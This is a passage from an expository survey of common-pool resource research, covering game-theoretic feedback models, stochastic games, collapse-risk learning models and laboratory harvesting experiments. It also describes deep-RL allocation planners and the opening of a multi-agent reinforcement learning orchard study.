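A good harvest can bring in more users, as when well-fed animals have more offspring or profits attract more boats. *Game-environment feedback dynamics in growing population* (Das Bairagya, Mondal and colleagues, 2021) adds this growth to the game of Weitz and colleagues, in which cooperators restore the resource and defectors degrade it. Each type multiplies at a rate equal to its payoff, and all payoffs shrink towards zero as the population approaches a ceiling.

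Once the population is full, both types earn nothing further, so the mix of strategies stops changing. The resource then recovers completely if more than 1/(1 + θ) of the users are cooperators and collapses if fewer are. In a growing population, the starting state therefore determines whether the resource recovers, even when users face a prisoner's dilemma at every resource level. In a population of fixed size, that dilemma would always end in collapse.

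For example, suppose θ = 1.5, so recovery requires 40% cooperators. When two cooperators meet, they earn 4 each, and when two defectors meet, they earn 1.25 each. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector earns 4.5 and the cooperator earns 1. If 100 users multiply until they reach a ceiling of 10,000, the resource survives if at least about 56% cooperate at the start. With a ceiling of a million, about 70% must cooperate at the start, because defectors have longer to increase their share. A ceiling can also ruin a resource that would survive with a fixed population, if the share of cooperators stops changing before scarcity has brought back enough of them.

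The freezing depends on the assumption that crowding reduces every payoff by the same proportion. In real populations, deaths keep making room for new users, so selection continues even when total numbers are stable. Bairagya and colleagues allowed for this in their 2022 model by separating births from deaths, and they also let the resource regrow by itself. Cooperators can then outcompete defectors if crowding harms defectors more. Suppose a cooperator's birth rate is 4 and a defector's is 4.5 in a rich environment full of cooperators, but each additional user raises a cooperator's death rate by 0.001 and a defector's by 0.0015. Cooperators can maintain a population of 4,000, and at that size defectors die faster than they reproduce. If crowding harmed both types equally, the defectors would spread.

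Neither model includes the most obvious danger of population growth, which is higher demand. In both, the total harvest rate depends on the shares of cooperators and defectors, so doubling the number of users doesn't change it. *Hypochaos prevents tragedy of the commons in discrete-time eco-evolutionary game dynamics* (2024) justifies a similar harvest term by arguing that only a random fraction of the users harvest at any one time. But a fixed fraction of a larger population is more users, so the argument works only if something limits the number harvesting at once, such as the number of boats a harbour can hold.

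Growth that does raise demand can cancel the benefits of restraint. In the example at the start of this section, suppose each user needs to land 1% of the carrying capacity per period, and the population grows when users land more than this and shrinks when they land less. Ten cooperators land 2.5% each, so their numbers rise until there are sixteen, the stock is down to 20% of capacity, and each lands only 1%. If each user took half as large a share of the stock, the resource would support 24 users and the stock would stay at 40%, but each user would still land only 1%. As under open access, newcomers take up the surplus that restraint creates.

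Defectors make matters worse because they can live on a smaller stock. They harvest the 1% they need when the resource is only 7% full, a level at which cooperators get a third of what they need. Cooperators die out, leaving about six defectors, and the stock survives only because hunger limits the number of defectors. To keep the gains from restraint, a group has to control its membership as well as its harvests. Li and colleagues list clearly defined boundaries among the features that Ostrom found in lasting institutions.

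## Players who remember and learn in a changing environment

Users in the last two sections mostly had no memory of one another. In the feedback game of Weitz and colleagues, cooperators die out if defectors earn more at every resource level. *Evolution of cooperation in stochastic games* (Hilbe, Šimsa and colleagues, 2018) shows that cooperation can survive even then if the same players meet repeatedly and remember what happened.

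They use a stochastic game, a type of game Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. The environment is in one of several states, each with its own payoffs. The current state, the players' choices and sometimes chance determine the state in the next round. An ordinary repeated game is the special case with a single state.

### How a poorer game can make cooperation pay

In the main example, two players decide in each round whether to cooperate. Cooperating costs a player c = 1 and gives the other player a benefit, which is b₁ = 2 in a rich game and b₂ = 1.2 in a poor one. In both games, a player gets 1 more in the current round by defecting than by cooperating, whatever the other player does. They play the rich game in the next round only if both cooperated in the current one.

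Suppose both players use a strategy called win-stay, lose-shift. It cooperates if both players did the same thing in the previous round and defects otherwise. As long as they cooperate in the rich game, each earns 1 per round. A player who defects once gains 1. In the next round both defect, so the cheater earns 0 instead of 1. They then cooperate again, but in the poor game, where each earns 0.2 instead of 1. After that they are back in the rich game. The cheater has lost 1.8 to gain 1. In general, cheating does not pay if

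2b₁ − b₂ ≥ 2c.

The later loss would be 1, no more than the gain, if the players always stayed in the rich game, and only 0.2 if they always stayed in the poor game. It is large enough to be a deterrent only because the players move from one game to the other.

Hilbe and colleagues tested all eight rules in which the players' last choices alone determine the next game. The rules differ in what follows when both cooperate, when both defect and when only one defects. The last case makes no difference to this calculation, because both players then defect and earn nothing in either game. That leaves four combinations:

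| After both cooperate | After both defect | Later loss from one defection (gain: 1) | Does cooperation evolve? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich game | Poor game | 1.8 | Yes |
| Rich game | Rich game | 1.0 | No |
| Poor game | Poor game | 0.2 | No |
| Poor game | Rich game | −0.6 | No |

The last column comes from simulations with 100 players whose strategies respond only to the previous round. Everyone plays everyone else, and players tend to copy those who earn more. Occasionally a player tries a random strategy, and one move in a thousand is a mistake. Under six of the eight rules, the players spend more time in the rich game than in the poor one, but they cooperate under only two, so a rich environment is not enough to make players cooperate. If the benefit in the rich game is larger, close to 3, cooperation also evolves under the rule in the second row, where the poor game does not help deter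 cheats.

### How quickly the environment declines

Hilbe and colleagues also studied groups of four. Each player contributes 1 or nothing, and the players split the total equally after it is multiplied by a factor that depends on how many of them cooperated in the previous round. If all four cooperate, each earns at most 0.6 per round on average.

| Decline | Factor after 4 cooperators | After 3 | After 2 | After 1 | After 0 | Cooperation | Average payoff |
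|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 1.6 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 90% | 0.54 |
| Gradual | 1.6 | 1.45 | 1.3 | 1.15 | 1 | 77% | 0.46 |
| Delayed | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1 | 68% | 0.40 |
| None | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 15% | 0.09 |

Players do best in the least forgiving environment because few defect when a single defector spoils it for everyone. "Delayed" here means that the environment tolerates up to three defectors, not that it declines slowly. A separate two-player model covers slow decline. It has three states, and the environment drops one state each time both players defect. With a benefit of 1.8 in the best state and 1.4 in the worst, cooperation reached 63% when the first drop did all the damage, 57% when the damage was gradual, 53% when only the second drop did harm and 45% when neither did. The order is the same, but the differences are small because the worst state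 is not very bad.

Larger groups need only slightly higher returns if any defection leads to the poor game. With a factor of 1.2 in the poor game, win-stay, lose-shift is stable if the factor in the rich game is at least 1.3 for two players, 1.45 for four and 1.6 for a group of any size. Mistakes are a bigger problem because they affect more rounds as the group grows. At one mistake per thousand moves, at least one player slips in 0.4% of rounds in a group of four and 63% in a group of a thousand. *Collective cooperative intelligence*, by Barfuss and colleagues, also warns that reciprocity is hard to stabilise among many mostly anonymous participants.

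Cooperation fails altogether if players care only about the current round, or if they make mistakes in more than about a tenth of their moves. At discount factors between 0.9 and 0.99, players cooperate substantially even without a changing environment. They mostly use the grim trigger, which works as long as the first mistake is too far in the future to matter much. The changing environment matters most in very long relationships, where players have to recover from mistakes.

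The damage must also hurt the player who causes it. Hilbe and colleagues give an example in which the first player to defect while the other cooperates receives the benefit in every later round, and the other takes the loss. Both players therefore want to defect first, and mutual defection is the only equilibrium, however patient they are.

### Recovery after collapse

In the examples so far, one round of joint cooperation restores the rich game. Hilbe and colleagues also study a version in which any defection leads to the poor game, and each round of joint cooperation there restores the rich game with probability q. With benefits of 1.9 in the rich game and 1.4 in the poor one, a single defection from the rich game lowers the defector's payoff by 0.9 in the next round and then by 0.5 per round until recovery, which takes 1/q rounds on average. The total loss averages 1.4 if recovery is certain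 and 3.4 if q is 0.2.

Slow recovery therefore deters cheating, but it also makes honest mistakes more harmful. If recovery is impossible, the first mistake traps the players in the poor game, where the benefit is too small to sustain cooperation. In the simulations, payoffs were highest at an intermediate value of q.

Impatient players may fail to restore the resource even when recovery is possible. At a discount factor of 0.9, win-stay, lose-shift players in the poor game will keep cooperating only if q is at least about 0.23. If recovery is less likely than that, each would rather take the immediate gain. They may still cooperate in the rich game for fear of losing it, but once it is gone they cannot return to it. Wagener and de Zeeuw reach a similar conclusion for lakes and other systems with tipping points. A group whose members only partly cooperate can bring about recovery, but with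 more difficulty, and damage that is naturally reversible may be socially irreversible.

The most extreme case is an interaction that can end for good. Let p be the chance that a round with a defection ends it, and β the discount factor. A population that always cooperates can then resist permanent defectors if

p ≥ (1 − β)c/(β(b₁ − c)).

With b₁ = 2 and c = 1, p must be at least 0.1% if β is 0.999, and 11% if β is 0.9. Players don't need to retaliate, because the environment supplies the penalty. Raising p further makes players more cooperative but eventually lowers their payoffs, because mistakes can also end the interaction.

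### Knowing the state of the resource

Players in these models can see which game they are in. Kleshnina, Hilbe and colleagues (2023), in *The effect of environmental information on evolution of cooperation in stochastic games*, compared them with players who remember each other's last moves but cannot respond to which game they are in. In both main examples, the benefit of cooperation is 1.8 in the rich game and 1.3 in the poor one, the cost is 1, and any defection in the rich game leads to the poor one. The examples differ only in how players return to the rich game.

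In the first, the rich game returns after one poor round, whatever the players do. Informed players learn to cooperate, while uninformed ones mostly defect. Uninformed players can rely only on ordinary win-stay, lose-shift, under which both defect during the poor round and cooperate again when the rich game returns. A cheater therefore loses only 0.8. Informed players can refuse to cooperate when the rich game first returns and reconcile during the next poor round, which raises the cheater's loss to 2.1.

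In the second example, the poor game continues until at least one player cooperates. Ordinary win-stay, lose-shift now works without information, because players who have both defected must spend a round cooperating in the poor game. Both populations cooperate often, but the uninformed one cooperates more. Informed players drift toward slightly different strategies that do just as well at first, but defectors can invade some of these.

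Information can also do harm when recovery is slow. When each round of joint cooperation had a 20% chance of restoring the environment, uninformed players settled on win-stay, lose-shift. Many informed players instead adopted a more ambitious version, which stops cooperating if the environment is still poor after a round of joint cooperation. This made it easier for defectors to invade.

Such cases are exceptions. Kleshnina and colleagues examined all 64 two-state games without chance transitions. When payoffs had a real influence on imitation, information about the resource made no difference in 21 games and increased cooperation in most of the others. Ignorance had a sizeable advantage in only two. A wider search of 46,656 games with chance transitions gave similar results. These results concern knowledge of the resource, whereas the hidden catches in the fish war limited what users knew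 about each other's actions.

### Reciprocity, rewards and fines

Resources usually change gradually rather than jumping between two states. *Adaptive dynamics of eco-evolutionary repeated games* (Mandal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) combines repeated interactions with the gradually changing resource of Weitz and colleagues. Each strategy consists of the probability of cooperating after the other player has cooperated and the probability of cooperating after the other player has defected. Mutations change these probabilities slightly, and a mutant spreads if it earns more than the existing population.

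For a game in which cooperating costs c and gives the other player b, their equations imply that both probabilities rise if

P(cooperate after cooperation) − P(cooperate after defection) > c/b.

With c = 1 and b = 2, players must be at least 50 percentage points more likely to cooperate with someone who has just cooperated than with someone who has just defected. A payment of 0.4 for cooperating, or a fine of 0.4 for defecting, lowers the effective cost to 0.6 and the required difference to 30 points. Incentives that are too small to make cooperation worthwhile in a single round can therefore make it worthwhile over repeated rounds if players reciprocate. Mandal and colleagues find that rewards and punishments can prevent ruin even when defecting has the higher payoff while the resource is full. For some payoffs, the resource level and the players' strategies keep oscillating.

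Players may not need memory if they interact only with neighbours. In *Evolutionary dynamics with game transitions*, each player has k neighbours and simply cooperates or defects. In a constant environment, cooperation spreads if b/c exceeds k. If the players' behaviour changes the game, b/c only has to exceed k − k′, where k′ measures the effect of the changes.

### Learners who face a possible collapse

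Hilbe's players punish one another and also suffer from the poorer game. Barfuss, Donges and colleagues (2020), in *Caring for the future can turn tragedy into comedy*, ask whether the prospect of collapse alone is enough to sustain cooperation. In their model, N users start in a prosperous state, where each can contribute c to a public good. The contributions are multiplied by f and shared equally. Each defector adds p/N to the chance that the environment collapses before the next round, so the chance is p if everyone defects. After a collapse, everyone receives a low payoff until the environment recovers, which happens with probability q per round.

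The users learn by actor-critic reinforcement learning. One part of the learner estimates how much future payoff to expect in each state, and the other shifts behaviour toward actions that turn out better than this estimate. Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Collaboration in uncertain times can turn tragedy into comedy* (2020) compares the process to replicator dynamics, except that learners can take changes of state into account.

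If everyone else cooperates, a user who defects once saves c but loses its own share of the return, a net gain of c(1 − f/N). Let L be the difference between its payoff per round under full cooperation and after a collapse. Full cooperation is an equilibrium if the gain is no larger than the expected loss:

c(1 − f/N) ≤ β × (p/N) × L/(1 − β + βq).

The last fraction is the total discounted loss from a collapse that lasts until recovery. The condition has the same form as the deterrence inequality for communities that punish overuse, except that the added chance of collapse replaces the chance of detection.

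Barfuss Lab's *Ecological Public Good*, the documentation for the model's code, gives an example with N = 2, c = 5, f = 1.2, p = 0.2, q = 0.1 and a payoff of −4 after a collapse. Two cooperators earn 1 each, and two defectors earn 0. A lone defector earns 3, and its partner loses 2, so any single round is a prisoner's dilemma. At a discount factor of 0.9, however, a player who defects against a cooperator gains 2 now but loses 2.4 later, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium. It remains one down to a discount factor of 0.87.

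Mutual defection is also an equilibrium in this example. If the other user defects, collapse is likely anyway, and the expected loss from defecting drops to 1.0. A user does better by cooperating only if the other cooperates in at least 84% of prosperous rounds, so the learners' initial behaviour affects the outcome. A worse collapse can remove this second equilibrium. Barfuss's *On Caring for the Future under Risk of Collapse* describes how greater concern for the future, if collapse is severe and distant enough, turns the tragedy first into a coordination problem and then into a "comedy", in which cooperating is best whatever others do.

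The table applies the model to a collapse that leaves each of the two users with −10 per round.

| Chance of collapse per round if both defect | Chance of recovery per round | Discount factor needed for mutual cooperation to be an equilibrium | Discount factor needed for cooperating to be best whatever the other does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10% | 0.27 | 0.42 |
| 20% | 0% | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| 20% | 10% | 0.69 | 0.83 |
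| 20% | 50% | 0.95 | Impossible |
| 2% | 1% | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| 2% | 10% | Impossible | Impossible |

A distant collapse can deter even patient users only if recovery is also slow. In the last row, the environment recovers so much faster than it collapses that users gain more by defecting at any discount factor.

Group size matters much more than in Hilbe's model. With the original example's probabilities and a discount factor of 0.9, two users can sustain cooperation only if a collapse makes each of them lose at least 4.2 per round. The required loss rises to 46 for ten users and 521 for a hundred. This loss divided by the number of users approaches a constant in large groups. Barfuss and colleagues found that the constant does not depend on f, which is usually thought to drive the dilemma. Raising f from 1.2 to 3 lowers the required loss for a hundred users only from 521 to 512.

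### Does a threatened collapse help?

The losses in the last example have to be large because one defector among a hundred raises the chance of collapse by only 0.2 percentage points. In Hilbe's main example, any single defection triggers the poor game. If a single defector likewise created the whole 20% risk here, a loss of 5.2 per round would be enough. Most shared resources are closer to Barfuss's assumption. For example, one extra boat in a large fleet barely changes the stock. Hilbe's results apply better to small groups, or to rules that close a fishery for everyone after any breach.

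Users in these models care about average payoffs, so uncertainty alone does not weaken the threat. A 10% chance of losing 20 deters them as much as a certain loss of 2. A delayed loss deters them less. At a discount factor of 0.9, a certain loss of 1.8 outweighs an immediate gain of 1 only if it arrives within five rounds. The models don't show whether people treat uncertain losses this way, and Barfuss and colleagues call for experiments.

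A risk that users cannot influence makes cooperation harder to sustain. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) argues that a danger of extinction makes societies value the future less, which weakens their incentive to prevent it. In the two-user example with a payoff of −4 after a collapse, suppose an unrelated disaster has a 5% chance per round of ending everything. The effective discount factor then falls from 0.9 to 0.855, below the 0.87 that cooperation requires. *Ecologically-mediated collective action in commons with tipping elements* (Barfuss, Donges and Bethge, 2024) finds that tipping points can create incentives that either help or harm conservation.

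Users must also believe in the threat for it to deter them. If one of the two users in that example thinks the chance of collapse is 2% instead of 20%, it expects to gain 2 now and lose 0.24 later by defecting, so it defects. The other user, who has the right figure, then does better by defecting too. Barfuss and colleagues suggest that polarised beliefs about climate change could threaten global agreements for similar reasons.

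## Groups of people harvesting a simulated resource

All the models so far depend on assumptions about how users decide, but in laboratory games people make the decisions themselves. Researchers give a small group a simulated resource, pay each member for what they harvest, and change one rule at a time.

### Messages and fines

In *Lab Experiments for the Study of Social-Ecological Systems* (2010), Janssen, Holahan and colleagues had groups of five collect tokens in real time from a shared grid of 29 by 29 cells. Each token was worth 2 cents, and new ones appeared at a rate that depended on the density of those remaining. Each period lasted four minutes and started with 210 tokens, covering a quarter of the cells. A group that took everything at once would collect only a few more than 210. The best strategy was to let the tokens spread to half the cells, keep them at that density and clear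 the grid just before time ran out, which would yield about 665.

The 33 groups played six periods each. In three of these, members could neither communicate nor punish. In the other three, depending on the treatment, they could exchange text messages before each period, fine one another during it, or do both. A fine cost the punisher one token and the target two.

Groups that started without messages or fines emptied the grid in about 90 seconds, and they got faster with practice. The researchers' regression implies that these groups collected about 289 tokens in the first period and 269 in the third. Once they could send messages, they collected about 407 tokens, rising to 442 two periods later. Many groups agreed not to harvest for a set time. The grid started below its most productive density, so anyone who waited alone would only have left more tokens for the others.

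The messages were not binding, and purely selfish players would have broken their agreements. Yet groups continued to show restraint after communication ended. Those that had communicated in the first three periods went on to collect about 121 more tokens per period than groups that had never communicated.

Fines did not help when players could not communicate. Fined players went on harvesting like everyone else, perhaps because they could not tell whether others objected to how fast, where or how much they harvested. When groups could communicate, fined players slowed down. Players also feared retaliation, and without communication 13% of those fined retaliated. But the fines may have been too small. Groups imposed about three fines per period, which took six tokens in total from the targets, while the average player collected nearly 60. In the deterrence inequality for communities that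 punish overuse, such a small penalty would not outweigh the gain from harvesting fast.

Groups that could send messages and impose fines collected less after losing both options, whereas groups that could only send messages did not collect less after losing that option. The decline occurred in groups that had used the fines. Janssen and colleagues suspect that fining erodes agreements, but the groups that used fines may have been less cooperative to begin with.

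Elinor Ostrom, James Walker and Roy Gardner had tested similar rules in 1992 with a resource that did not change from round to round. *Decision Making in a Dynamic Common Pool Resource Experiment* (Chapman, 2017) summarises their results. The table shows net yields, as percentages of the maximum, for groups whose members had large budgets to spend on harvesting.

| Rules | Yield before the cost of fining | Yield after the cost of fining |
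|---|---|---|
| No discussion, no fines | 21% | 21% |
| Fines only | 37% | 9% |
| One discussion | 55% | 55% |
| Repeated discussion | 73% | 73% |
| One discussion, fines imposed by the researchers | 85% | 67% |
| One discussion, group chose to have fines | 93% | 90% |
| One discussion, group chose not to have fines | 56% | 56% |

Here fines reduced overuse, but without discussion people used them so often that the group ended up worse off. Groups that chose fines broke their agreements 4% of the time, compared with 42% for groups that declined them. Some of this gap may be due to differences between the groups that chose fines and those that didn't. *Synergistic effects of voting and enforcement* provides evidence that the choice itself also matters. In that experiment, people who had lost a vote on a rule plundered the resource if nobody enforced the rule, while enforcement without a vote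 weakened people's own reasons for cooperating.

### Regrowth and rule-followers

Groups playing under the same rules can get very different results. Chapman gave each of 16 groups of four an account of 32 lab dollars that regrew logistically over 20 rounds. Members could not communicate, and each could withdraw up to 10 lab dollars per round. If everyone took 4, the account returned to 32, but if everyone took 5, it regrew only to 27. Selfish players who knew when the game would end would have emptied the account in the first round. Some groups made it last to the end, while others destroyed it early. The less successful groups overdrew more often and by larger amounts.

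Kimbrough and Vostroknutov (2015), in *The social and ecological determinants of common pool resource sustainability*, tested whether the resource's regrowth and the type of people in a group explain such differences. Each group's account of tokens regained a fixed fraction of the gap between its remaining tokens and 360, but it stopped growing if fewer than 30 remained. Regrowth was therefore fastest just above the level at which it stopped.

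Their model predicts that users will preserve the resource indefinitely if it regrows fast enough. Suppose four users always leave exactly 30 tokens and share the regrowth equally. A user who takes those 30 gives up a quarter of all future regrowth. If the account regains half the gap each period, that quarter is 41 tokens per period, so the user is worse off after one period. If the account regains only a tenth of the gap, the quarter is 8 tokens, and a user who expects fewer than four more periods does better by taking the 30.

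Before the game, each participant guided a figure past five red lights on a screen. Waiting at the lights cost money, and nothing prevented people from walking through. The researchers used the results to sort participants into groups. Chapman reports that a fast-growing resource survived only if the group included at least some rule-followers, while a slow-growing one survived only in groups made up entirely of strong rule-followers. Kimbrough and Vostroknutov conclude that favourable regrowth is necessary but not sufficient for a resource to survive. "Necessary" seems too strong, since some groups sustained the slow-growing resource.

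Rule-followers hold back only under some conditions. In an earlier experiment, Kimbrough and Vostroknutov used the same kind of test to sort people into groups without telling them. Groups of rule-followers kept contributing to a public good, while contributions in groups of rule-breakers declined. In unsorted groups, the two types behaved alike. A rule-follower among rule-breakers apparently stops cooperating, as a player using a reciprocal strategy would. In many of the imitation models, by contrast, cooperators keep harvesting lightly until they copy someone who does better.

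People who are willing to cooperate may still overuse a resource if they misjudge it. *How experience affects sustainable behavior when sharing a common pool resource* (2026) reports that most participants struggled to learn sustainable harvesting even when their partners were willing to cooperate, partly because they had difficulty learning how the resource and the other users would respond. Models that assume people are selfish but calculate accurately leave out this cause of overuse.

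People may also respond to the threat of collapse differently from the users in Barfuss and colleagues' model, who respond to expected losses. Caroline Schill and colleagues (2015) had groups of four harvest a stock of 50 whose regrowth could drop sharply if the stock fell below 20. According to Chapman's summary, groups were about equally likely to cross that threshold whether the drop was certain or had one of several lower probabilities. Members could talk to one another, which may have mattered more than how likely the drop was.

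### A prize for the better group

In the online game that Tu and colleagues ran at Berkeley and at Yunnan University in China, more players cooperated when only the group with the larger total harvest earned money than when everyone did. Members of the winning group still earned in proportion to their own harvests. The prize gave group members the shared goal of beating the other group, and conserving the resource was only a means to that goal.

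Two groups of 20 played at the same time, each with its own resource that grew logistically. Players chose repeatedly between a low and a high harvest rate. They could see the level of the resource, the choice and payoff of one neighbour, and the share of their neighbours who cooperated. Each resource started half full, and a game ended when the resource ran out or after 40 time units, a limit the players did not know.

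The 20 players' total harvest rate was 70% of the regeneration rate if all cooperated and 110% if all defected, so the resource could survive only if more than a quarter of them cooperated. The table shows the approximate shares of cooperators and the long-run results that the researchers' equations give for them.

| Players and payment | Cooperators | Stock, as a share of carrying capacity | Harvest, as a share of the maximum sustainable yield |
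|---|---|---|---|
| Yunnan, own harvest | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Berkeley, own harvest | 40% | 6% | 23% |
| Berkeley, better group only | 60% | 14% | 48% |
| Yunnan, better group only | 80% | 22% | 69% |
| Everyone cooperates | 100% | 30% | 84% |

By these figures, the group prize roughly doubled the harvest that the Berkeley players could have sustained, and it kept the Yunnan players' resource from collapsing. Defecting was still profitable unless it put the group's victory at risk. With 80% of a group cooperating, a player who switched to defecting would harvest about 43% more and lower the long-run stock only from 22% to 20%.

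Everyone played ten games for individual pay before the ten games for the group prize, so practice could explain some of the increase. Practice probably does not explain all of it, because in the token game it made people harvest faster when they could not communicate. Tu and colleagues suggest that culture contributed to the difference between the two universities, but they ran only three experiments at each site, and the participants may have differed in other ways.

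### Short games and small stakes

Players in the token game had little at stake. Each would have earned about $1.50 more per period if their group had achieved the best possible result instead of the usual one without communication. People who live off a fishery have more to lose from its collapse, but they may also be unable to afford a season without fishing. The game's small stakes could therefore make restraint look either easier or harder than it is for them.

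Evidence from outside the laboratory is less encouraging. Charles Noussair and colleagues (2015) had fishermen fish from a real pond in groups of four for four one-hour periods. To mimic regrowth, they added fish after each period according to how many remained. Chapman recounts that they found no evidence of cooperation. Janssen and colleagues (2013) let villagers in Colombia and Thailand, as well as students, choose their own harvesting rules. The villagers broke the rules more often than the students did. Janssen suggested that people distrusted regulations proposed by outsiders, so a rule chosen in an experiment may not have the authority of one a village developed itself.

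Games that last less than an hour also cannot show whether restraint survives for years. The number of players is fixed, so success cannot attract newcomers, and there is little time for the slow loss of enforcers that Sethi and Somanathan describe. The end of a game also distorts behaviour, because tokens left on the grid after four minutes are worthless and even the best strategy destroys the stock at the end. Some effects fade within a single experiment. In *From self-interest to collective action*, Montero-Porras, Suchon and colleagues (2025) gave people a default harvest. A high default raised harvests and a low one reduced them, but both effects wore off, and the low default lost its effect sooner. A shorter experiment could have made the low default look like a lasting remedy.

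These limits restrict how far the results extend, but they do not justify assuming that everyone is selfish. *A behavioral perspective on the governance of common resources*, Janssen's review of experiments and field studies, concludes that this assumption cannot explain what people do, and that an explanation must include trust, social norms, reputation and conditional cooperation.

### A learned rule for sharing the resource

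In the experiments above, people decide for themselves how much to take. *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour in a common-pool resource problem* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments in which a central planner hands out the resource instead. The pool starts with 200 units, its maximum. Each round, the planner divides some or all of it among four players, who each decide how much to return and keep the rest as earnings. Returned units grow by 40% before they go back into the pool. If the planner hands out all 200 units, the players must return 71% to refill the pool, which leaves them about 14 units each per round.

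The simplest planners combine two rules. Equal allocation gives everyone a quarter of the pool, and proportional allocation divides the pool according to what each player returned in the previous round. With R for the pool, a player receives

wR/4 + (1 − w)R × (own return/total returns),

where w is 1 for equal allocation and 0 for proportional allocation.

The researchers also trained a planner by deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Because training on people would have taken too many games, the researchers first used several hundred recorded games to train other networks to imitate people, then trained the planner on these virtual players. Its reward was the players' total earnings, with no bonus for equality. The researchers then tested each rule on 40 new groups of people for 40 rounds. The Gini coefficient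 in the table measures inequality of earnings, from 0 (all equal) to 1 (one player has everything).

| Allocation | Games that lasted all 40 rounds | Games that lasted with all four players | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 5% | 5% | About 0.1 |
| Half equal, half proportional | 30% | 30% | About 0.1 |
| Proportional | 60% | 0% | Just under 0.4 |
| Learned | 65% | More than a third | Just over 0.2 |

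Equal allocation let players keep everything they received while others refilled the pool, and most pools soon ran out. Inequality was low mainly because nobody earned much. Under proportional allocation, a player who returned nothing in one round received nothing in the next, so they had nothing to return and were permanently excluded. Often a single player was left to maintain the pool. Compared with proportional allocation, the learned planner kept the pool from running out only slightly more often, but it kept more people in the game and total earnings were about 150% higher.

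When the pool was low, the learned planner favoured players who returned a lot. It shared more equally when the pool was full. If players returned nothing, it typically shut them out for one to five rounds, then made them a generous offer. Proportional allocation resembles the grim trigger in the fish war, whereas under the learned rule punishment is brief and players can recover from a mistake.

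Koster and colleagues then wrote a simple rule that imitates this behaviour by letting w depend on the pool:

w = (R/200)²².

With 200 units in the pool, everyone gets an equal share. At 190 units, w is 0.32, and a player who returned nothing last round still receives about 15 units. At 180 units that player receives about 4, and at 160 only 0.3. Such small amounts do not bring anyone back into the game, because players can return only whole units. Sharing equally therefore does little good unless the pool is nearly full.

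Under this rule, restraint also benefits even the first person to try it when the resource is scarce. When the pool is low, a player who is the only one to return anything receives almost all of it in the next round. This incentive is an assumption of the feedback games, and many resources lack it.

In a second experiment, players earned similar amounts under the simple rule and the learned planner, and more under either than under proportional allocation. The simple rule produced less inequality than the learned planner. In a third experiment, players earned more under a planner retrained on the new data than under the simple rule, again with more inequality. Players preferred the simple rule and judged it fairer and easier to understand. But the researchers had explained how the simple rule worked, while they told players facing the learned planner only that it aimed to maximise everyone's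 earnings, so some of the preference may be for having an explanation.

In a fourth experiment, groups played three games in a row without knowing when each would end. Earnings rose from the first game to the third under the retrained planner and fell under proportional allocation, so the planner's advantage did not depend on players' inexperience.

With all these planners, players can take from the pool only what the planner gives them, so the planner doesn't have to keep anyone out. Managers of most common-pool resources lack this power. The results therefore apply most directly to an authority that can already enforce individual quotas, such as an irrigation office that controls the gates.

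*Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (Oin, Zou and Wang, 2026) extended the idea to many overlapping pools, using simulated users instead of people. Each user has a pool and shares it with its neighbours in a network. Cooperators contribute to their own pool and to those of their neighbours, the contributions grow, and a planner divides each pool among the users connected to it. Users tend to copy neighbours who do better. Users whose resources fall too low cannot contribute.

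In networks where a few users have very many connections, equal allocation drove both cooperation and resources to nearly zero. Proportional allocation kept about half the users cooperating, with a Gini coefficient of about 0.65. A planner trained by reinforcement learning brought cooperation close to 100% and the Gini coefficient down to about 0.3.

Oin and colleagues again derived simpler rules from the planner's behaviour. Where everyone has the same number of connections, adjusting the allocation to the available resources is enough. Where connections are unequal, the allocation should depend on a pool's position in the network. Users with few connections need protection from poverty, those with a moderate number need rewards for contributing, and the best-connected need to share more of what accumulates around them. The simulated users copy success by a fixed formula, so it is unclear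 whether people in such a network would respond the same way.

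## Learning agents in a simulated orchard

In the token game, groups of five people cleared a shared grid. Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, built a counterpart in which the players are neural networks that start out acting at random. Most of the models in earlier sections give users a fixed choice between light and heavy harvesting, but these agents have to discover how to find food, whether to leave some of it growing, and what to do about rivals.

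### The rules of the orchard

The agents move around a grid and earn 1 point for each apple they eat. An empty apple cell regrows with a probability that depends on how many apples still hang within two cells of it:

| Apples nearby | Chance of regrowth per step | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Never regrows |
| 1 or 2 | 1% | 100 steps |
| 3 or 4 | 5% | 20 steps |
| 5 or more | 10% | 10 steps |

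An episode lasts 1,000 steps, after which the orchard returns to its initial state.

Suppose five apple cells form a small cross, each within range of all the others, and a single agent eats every new apple as soon as it appears. If the agent always leaves three apples, the two empty cells together produce 0.1 apples per step, or about 100 per episode. Leaving four yields about 50, and leaving one yields about 40. An agent that eats all five gets only those 5 apples. As in the logistic model, an intermediate stock is the most productive, but here one patch can die while the rest of the orchard thrives.

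In the main experiments, twelve agents learn at the same time. Each sees 20 cells ahead and 10 to either side. It can move, turn, stand still or fire a beam that removes any agent it hits from the game for 25 steps. A hit does not change anyone's points, but the target loses time it could have spent eating, and the shooter loses some by aiming.

Each agent has its own deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that estimates how many future points each action will bring. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate, occasionally tries a random one, and corrects its estimates as it receives points. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, an apple 100 steps in the future counts for about 37% of an apple now.

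Perolat and colleagues describe each group's behaviour with four measures:

- Efficiency is the number of apples that all the agents together eat per step.
- Equality is 1 minus the Gini coefficient, so it equals 1 when all agents eat the same amount.
- Sustainability is the average step at which agents eat their apples. Steady eating throughout an episode gives about 500, while stripping the orchard in the first 100 steps gives less than 100.
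- Peace is the average number of agents that are not in time-out.

### Depletion and recovery

An agent alone in a small orchard learned to harvest it almost optimally. Twelve agents in a larger orchard went through three phases.

For about the first 900 episodes, the agents were poor harvesters. They wandered around, ate the apples they came across and learned to stop firing the beam, since firing it brought them no benefit. Because they harvested so poorly, apples stayed plentiful, and the total harvest was close to its peak.

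The agents then became good enough at finding apples to strip the orchard by about the middle of each episode. At the low point, they collected less than half as many apples as they had when acting at random.

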